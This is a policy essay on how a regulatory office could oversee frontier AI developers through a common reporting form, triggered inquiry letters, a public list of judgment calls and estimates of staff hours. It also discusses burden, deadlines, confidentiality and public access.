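Ball and Ramakrishnan would place such duties on companies instead of models, for instance on any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each company would report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or risk, whether or not it called the result a new model. A company that retrained its model a little every day could then no longer avoid reporting on the grounds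 that it had launched nothing new. Companies would still decide what counts as "major", so the quarterly report is needed too.

Testing a form can expose bad fields before they become compulsory. The Commission is doing this with a different template under the AI Act. Certain organisations that use high-risk AI will fill in that template to assess the AI's effects on people's rights. According to Uuk, the Commission published a draft in November 2026, invited comments until 15 January, and asked for volunteers to test it. An office that oversees six developers could ask two of them to complete its draft form using last quarter's records.

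The second step is to publish the events that will normally trigger an inquiry:

- a serious incident, or a quarter in which the company did not search for incidents;
- a changed safety threshold, or a safeguard that stopped working;
- an answer that conflicts with another record, or that differs from the previous quarter's by more than a stated margin;
- a credible report from an employee, a customer or an outside researcher;
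- a random draw of one topic a year, which officials put to every developer on the same day.

Not searching is on the list because companies have a reason not to look if strict rules apply only to those that find something dangerous, as Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn. The random draw is similarly meant to give companies a reason to prepare for topics that are not in the news.

Developers can also predict letters more easily when regulators publish what triggers them. The AI Office judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents insufficient, but other developers can learn little from that judgment unless officials explain what would have been enough.

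For the annual letters, officials write one core set of questions for all companies and add a few specific to each. The AI Office's first requests roughly followed this pattern. An office might send six core questions and up to six company-specific ones, then follow up on the answers. The core questions let officials compare companies, and following up means they don't have to write questions in advance for every possible answer. An American federal agency would first have to check whether the Paperwork Reduction Act applied to the core set.

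Finally, the office needs a rule for moving questions between letters and the form. A question could enter the form at the next annual revision if officials have asked it in two rounds of letters, at least half the developers have answered, the answers have affected a decision each time, and officials can define every term in it. The three fields on refusals in capability tests would be good candidates.

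Officials could remove a field if every company has given the same answer for two years and nobody has used it in a decision. They should keep a few of these fields, however. Every company may answer yes to "Did your biological classifiers cover all traffic?" for years, but a single no would be urgent. Officials should check a sample of records for such a field from time to time, because a company can repeat last year's yes without looking. Both rules have to apply to the form's thresholds as well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to be ready to replace a measure altogether, not just change its value.

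Officials can also turn an open-ended duty into a checklist by interpreting the law. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) does this for the duty to decide who at a company is responsible for severe risks. The Code names four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report derives a detailed checklist from the legal text and from practice in other safety-critical industries. The checklist will make it easier for a company to see what it has missed. But the company could also write a name beside each responsibility and change nothing else, so officials should still ask what the person in charge of assurance last objected to, and what happened next.

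### What one year would cost

Suppose an office runs this regime for six developers. The hours in the table are assumptions and cover only the office's own staff.

| Task | Assumption | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the form and its guidance | Once a year | 400 |
| Read the forms and chase missing answers | 24 forms × 10 hours | 240 |
| Check forms against records | 6 developers × 40 hours | 240 |
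| Compare and publish the results | Once a year | 160 |
| Total for the form | | 1,040 |
| Draft the core questions | Once a year | 100 |
| Send annual letters, read replies and handle confidentiality claims | 6 developers × 120 hours | 720 |
| Write letters and read replies in triggered inquiries | 9 inquiries × 3 rounds × 100 hours | 2,700 |
| Check the replies in triggered inquiries | 9 inquiries × 120 hours | 1,080 |
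| Total for inquiries | | 4,600 |

The two instruments together take 5,640 hours. If each official has 1,500 hours a year for this work after leave, training and meetings, the office needs just under four people. That estimate leaves out managers, court cases, secure computer systems and any testing of models. Stan counted 36 people in the EU unit that evaluates models, though that unit deals with many more companies and has other work.

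Some assumptions matter far more than others. The next table shows what happens if one of them doubles and the rest stay the same.

| Assumption that doubles | Extra hours | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Number of triggered inquiries (9 to 18) | 3,780 | +67% |
| Rounds per triggered inquiry (3 to 6) | 2,700 | +48% |
| Hours to check replies in each triggered inquiry | 1,080 | +19% |
| Hours per annual letter | 720 | +13% |
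| Hours to revise the form | 400 | +7% |
| Hours to read each form | 240 | +4% |

The number of triggered inquiries is also among the hardest to predict. In a quiet year with three, the office would need 3,120 hours, or about two people. In a year with 24, it would need 11,940 hours, or about eight. An office that hired for the quiet year would fall behind when several developers had incidents at once, as in the summer of 2026. It can prepare by arranging to borrow staff and deciding which triggers can wait. Dropping the form would save at most 18% of the hours, and officials would have to collect many of the same facts by letter.

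### A public list of judgment calls

Some facts don't fit well in either instrument. For example, OpenAI decided to count refusals as successes. Other developers have to make the same judgment, so officials would like to compare their answers, but the reasons are too varied for tick boxes. Martino Lena's proposed taxonomy of judgment calls is meant for this kind of fact. She wants the AI Office to own it and include it in the next revision of the Code.

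The list would follow the stages already in the Code, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. For each decision on the list, a company would state its choice and the principle behind it. The office would look for patterns, such as a company that often decides differently from the rest, and could then challenge those choices.

She gives two examples besides the rule on refusals. The first is the release of Astra despite weaker monitoring, which depended on what counts as safe enough, a question she argues better science alone would not settle. The second concerns company policy. Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later Dario Amodei committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. The company may have made both decisions in good faith, but nothing obliged it to explain how they fitted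 together.

For refusals, an entry might look like this:

- Decision: how to score a refused question in a test of dangerous capabilities.
- Choice: failure, success, left out of the score, or other.
- Reason, and the main alternative that the company rejected.
- Who decided, and when the company will review the decision.

Every company answers the entry at the same point, as on a form, but has to give its own reasons, as in a letter. The entry would also make inquiries less work. If five developers leave refusals out of the score and one counts them as failures, officials know which company to write to and what to ask.

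A first version of the list based on public documents would favour choices that companies have already disclosed, so officials would have to add hidden ones as inquiries uncovered them. Companies may also disagree about which decisions involve values, and a list with dozens of entries for every model would soon fill up with boilerplate. A regulator could begin with ten entries, have companies update only those that have changed, and pick two each year for closer questioning. The Code will probably be revised every two years, so the regulator would also need a way to add entries between revisions.

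Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. Martino Lena considers this access necessary but not sufficient, because people inside a company can still mistake a value judgment for a technical one. With a list, such a team would know where to look and could check whether the stated reasons matched what it saw.

### Burden and unequal treatment

Developers can fairly object that two instruments mean twice the paperwork. If a company needs four hours of work for every hour the office puts in, the regime in the example would take 3,760 hours a year at each company, or about two and a half full-time people. At $400,000 each, they would cost $1 million, or 0.1% of the $1 billion in research spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest as a threshold. Companies of this size can afford that. Interrupting the few safety researchers who know the answers may be a bigger problem,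 so the office should avoid asking for the same fact twice.

A more specific complaint is that deadlines are too short. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, commented on the EU's draft rules for model evaluations and fines. The Commission had proposed giving companies at least 14 days to respond to its preliminary findings. CCIA Europe called this disproportionately tight and asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. It also asked for exceptions to the 50-page limit.

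In the final regulation, the European Commission set the minimum at 21 days and kept the page limit without the exceptions. It can extend a deadline if a company gives good reasons before the deadline passes, after considering whether the delay would harm the investigation. This appears to cover ordinary requests for information too, because the wording refers to deadlines under the AI Act itself as well as under the regulation. The compromise is reasonable, since companies that need more time can ask for it and officials don't have to give everyone two months.

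Companies may also object to unequal treatment if one gets five questions and its rival gets fifty. Different treatment is justified when the facts differ, but officials can misuse their discretion, and even honest ones disagree, as federal and state examiners did about the same banks. The core questions and published triggers set a minimum for every company. If a trigger occurs and officials don't open an inquiry, they should record why, so that an auditor can look for favouritism.

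A compulsory common form is also fairer to developers, because it assures each one that its competitors must disclose risks too. Kolt and colleagues point out that developers may hesitate to disclose without that assurance. They also suggest that companies that report should receive safety information from the others in return. A developer that learned of a rival's monitoring failure could then fix its own monitor before it failed too.

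### Fishing, secrets and public access

Officials who can ask anything may be tempted to search for violations they have no reason to suspect. CCIA Europe cited the AI Act's rule that authorities may request only data "strictly necessary" for their work. It wanted the Commission to demand access to a model only as a last resort, and preferably through the interface customers use. The Commission kept its broad powers of access in the final regulation, though the purpose of each evaluation limits them.

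For written questions, officials can answer the objection by naming the duty each question concerns and the gap it should fill. The random topic needs particular care because it is chosen without suspicion of a breach. If officials draw it only from a public list of legal duties, a company can see that the question concerns its compliance. A complete ban on exploratory questions would go too far, because it would limit officials to asking about dangers they already understood. A modest exception would allow one open question per inquiry, such as "What has changed in this area that we have not asked about?"

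Leaks are a more serious danger because nobody can undo them. CCIA Europe warned that an outside expert who evaluates several competing developers could carry secrets from one to another, or leave them all with the same security weaknesses by giving them the same advice. It asked for strict security requirements and a formal right to object to an expert. Under the final regulation, companies can object in writing and the Commission must assess an expert's security before the appointment, but one expert may still work on several developers. Banning this would make experts harder to find, because few people have the skills. It would also stop experts from comparing companies, which helps them spot one that is unusual.

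Regulators can reduce the damage from a leak by holding less information. Kolt and colleagues propose giving different agencies different information, so that a biosecurity agency might receive the details of a dangerous biological capability while others learn only that a report exists. Officials can also read the most sensitive records at the company and keep only their notes.

If developers answer their hardest questions in confidential letters, they may publish less, and outsiders will lose the chance to find mistakes. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argue for public reporting to clear standards in a report that Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024. They find systemic opacity in the AI industry and say greater transparency would support accountability, competition and public trust. They also call for independent checks, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harms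 after release.

An office can keep much of this benefit by publishing the form by default and requiring a public version of every reply. Under EU rules for proceedings that may end in a fine, the Commission can require a company to supply a version without its secrets and a short description of each passage it removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Officials could apply the same idea to ordinary inquiries, if the law allows it.

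Some information would still stay secret. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing companies' names from reports that could damage their reputation, but with six developers, readers could often guess the company. They also suggest protecting companies from legal liability that arises from reporting, which would encourage candour. That protection should cover only the act of reporting, or a developer could escape responsibility for an accident by reporting it first. The rule for moving questions into the form also helps reduce secrecy, because officials can take a question that one company first answered in confidence and require all six to answer it publicly.
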